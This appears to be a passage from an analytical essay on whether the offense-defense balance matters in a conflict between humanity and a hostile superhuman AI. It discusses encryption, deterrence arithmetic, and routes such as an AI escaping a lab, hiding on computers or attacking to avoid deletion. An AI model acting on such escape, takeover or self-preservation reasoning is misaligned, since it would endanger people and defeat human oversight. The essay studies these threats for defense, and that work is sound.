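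A better version of the premise is that the AI's advantage would be decisive at any balance the defenders could achieve. A large enough advantage in resources makes that true in a Tullock contest, but it doesn't when the defenders can cover every way in. The premise depends on whether the AI knows a way in that they cannot close, which is more likely if its advantage is skill than if it only has more computers. If it knows one that takes few resources to use, improving the other defenses won't help.

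Encryption can strongly limit what an attacker gains from superior resources. A commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *The offense-defense balance rarely changes* points out that anyone can now download free encryption software and be fairly confident that no government can break the encryption itself. Each bit added to a secret key doubles the work of trying every possible key. Ten more bits offset a thousandfold increase in the attacker's computing power, and thirty more offset a billionfold increase, with almost no extra work for the user.

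But a longer key does not guarantee protection against a better method of attack. Around the start of December 2026, three US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *AI #197* (2026), a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported the announcements before the details were clear and warned that AI will break things nobody had thought to list. A defense that attackers could not break at any level of spending can therefore fail within months if someone finds a new method of attack.

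Attackers can also go around encryption, so one secure area proves very little against a single attacker with many routes. The commenter who praised encryption added that a government could still catch someone through other mistakes, and an AI has even more freedom to choose its route. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* warns that several layers of defense may be useless if victory in one area, such as control of a weapon of mass destruction, is enough for a takeover. If there are ten such areas and defenders have an independent 95 percent chance of holding each, they have only about a 60 percent chance of holding all ten.

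Demski thinks it is a mistake to examine particular routes at all, since a superintelligence would probably find a better one than people can think of. He is probably right that people can't list everything it might try, but having more ideas does not guarantee that one of them will work. Even the best chess program can't win with only its king. The question to settle is whether humanity's defenses leave the AI the means to win, and anyone sure of the answer needs an argument about what the AI could do in the world as well as about how intelligent it is.

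### What the ratio is for

The fourth premise holds if the only use of the ratio is to predict who wins. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that scholars of international relations used the concept to judge how likely conflict was, as well as how opposing forces compared. Jervis wanted to know when two states could both feel safe. A cost ratio can help answer questions like his even when the outcome of a war is obvious.

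A better balance can deter an attacker that would still probably win. Suppose an AI has 100 times the defenders' resources, counts a failed attack as worth nothing, and values peace at 90 percent of what it would gain from a takeover. It attacks only if its chance of winning is above 90 percent. In the basic Tullock contest with a balance of 3, its chance is 97 percent, so it attacks. If the defenders raise the balance to 12, its chance falls to 89 percent, so it stays at peace.

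This is roughly what Buterin has in mind when he says that people don't need defenses good enough to win. A high probability that the attack would partly fail might discourage an AI that already had a powerful position. The Course Correct doubts that defensive technologies will deter many attackers. The balance needed to deter an AI depends heavily on what it expects from peace. If the AI in the example valued peace only half as much as a takeover, the defenders would need a balance of 100 instead of 12. If it expected people to delete it, no balance would deter it as long as it had any chance of winning. If people could credibly offer the AI a better future, that would help deter it, as better defenses would.

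Even defenders who expect to lose have to decide what to spend money on. Suppose each dollar spent on hardening an AI company's computers adds $20 to the cost of an attack, while each dollar spent on more missile interceptors adds four cents. A government could use that comparison to decide which to buy first, even if neither purchase would change its odds much.

Better defenses can also delay a defeat they can't prevent. Seth Herd, commenting on *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, thought its proposals could work against AIs of about human ability but not against one that could plan and invent at a superhuman level. He called them a stopgap that would provide months to years of greater safety, and thought this time might be crucial. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that longer timelines leave more room to develop and install defenses. Both accept that defenses are worth having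 if people have time to build them, and disagree mostly about whether people will have that time.

Each pair of opponents and each goal has its own offense-defense ratio, but the argument for irrelevance also treats "the balance" as one number. The Course Correct adds that improving one ratio can make another worse. In its example, Countryland walls off its borders to keep out Nationplace. Another neighbor, Stateground, has never used its stockpile of highly contagious biological weapons for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. Once the walls are up, Stateground can attack Countryland with much less risk to itself.

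A hostile AI and humanity likewise have many ratios between them. The ratio for copying itself out of a laboratory may be low, for staying hidden afterward somewhat higher, for running an economy without human workers perhaps very high, and for killing most people lower again. An AI with a given amount of resources might have enough for some of these goals but not others. Making one goal harder could also push it toward another, just as The Course Correct's invader might try for a whole country once taking half became less attractive. If people made it very difficult for an AI to hide on their computers but did nothing about pathogens, they might make a violent attack more appealing. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* warns that quick references to the balance between an AI and humanity are probably imprecise in many hidden ways, and the claim that this balance is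 irrelevant is one such reference.

### When nobody is attacking

A deeper objection is that a conflict with a superhuman AI would not have an attacker and a defender. People who clear a rainforest for timber and farmland are not trying to defeat its orangutans, and would cut down the same trees if none lived there. The orangutans spend nothing on defense, so the cost ratio is undefined. Rats, by contrast, thrive in cities despite constant efforts to kill them, because they can live on what people throw away. On this view, it is more useful to ask how much of what humans need an AI would also want, and whether people could survive on what it left, than to ask how much it would cost to defeat them.

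The comparison with orangutans fits a world in which the AI has already taken over. Before that, humans, unlike orangutans, control the land, power stations, chip factories and weapons that an AI would need. They can also tell when someone is trying to take these things, and they can cut the power to a data center. An AI that wants control of nuclear weapons has to get past the people and machines guarding them, and how hard that is depends on the offense-defense balance in the ordinary sense.

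The objection is harder to answer if nobody ever resists. Companies and governments might hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better, and find years later that they can't take back control. Mowshowitz expects very strong pressure toward this kind of handover, and thinks the known alternatives look even worse once a superintelligence exists. A company that lets an AI run its factories because its competitors have done so would not see this as a defeat, and it could do so even with excellent security.
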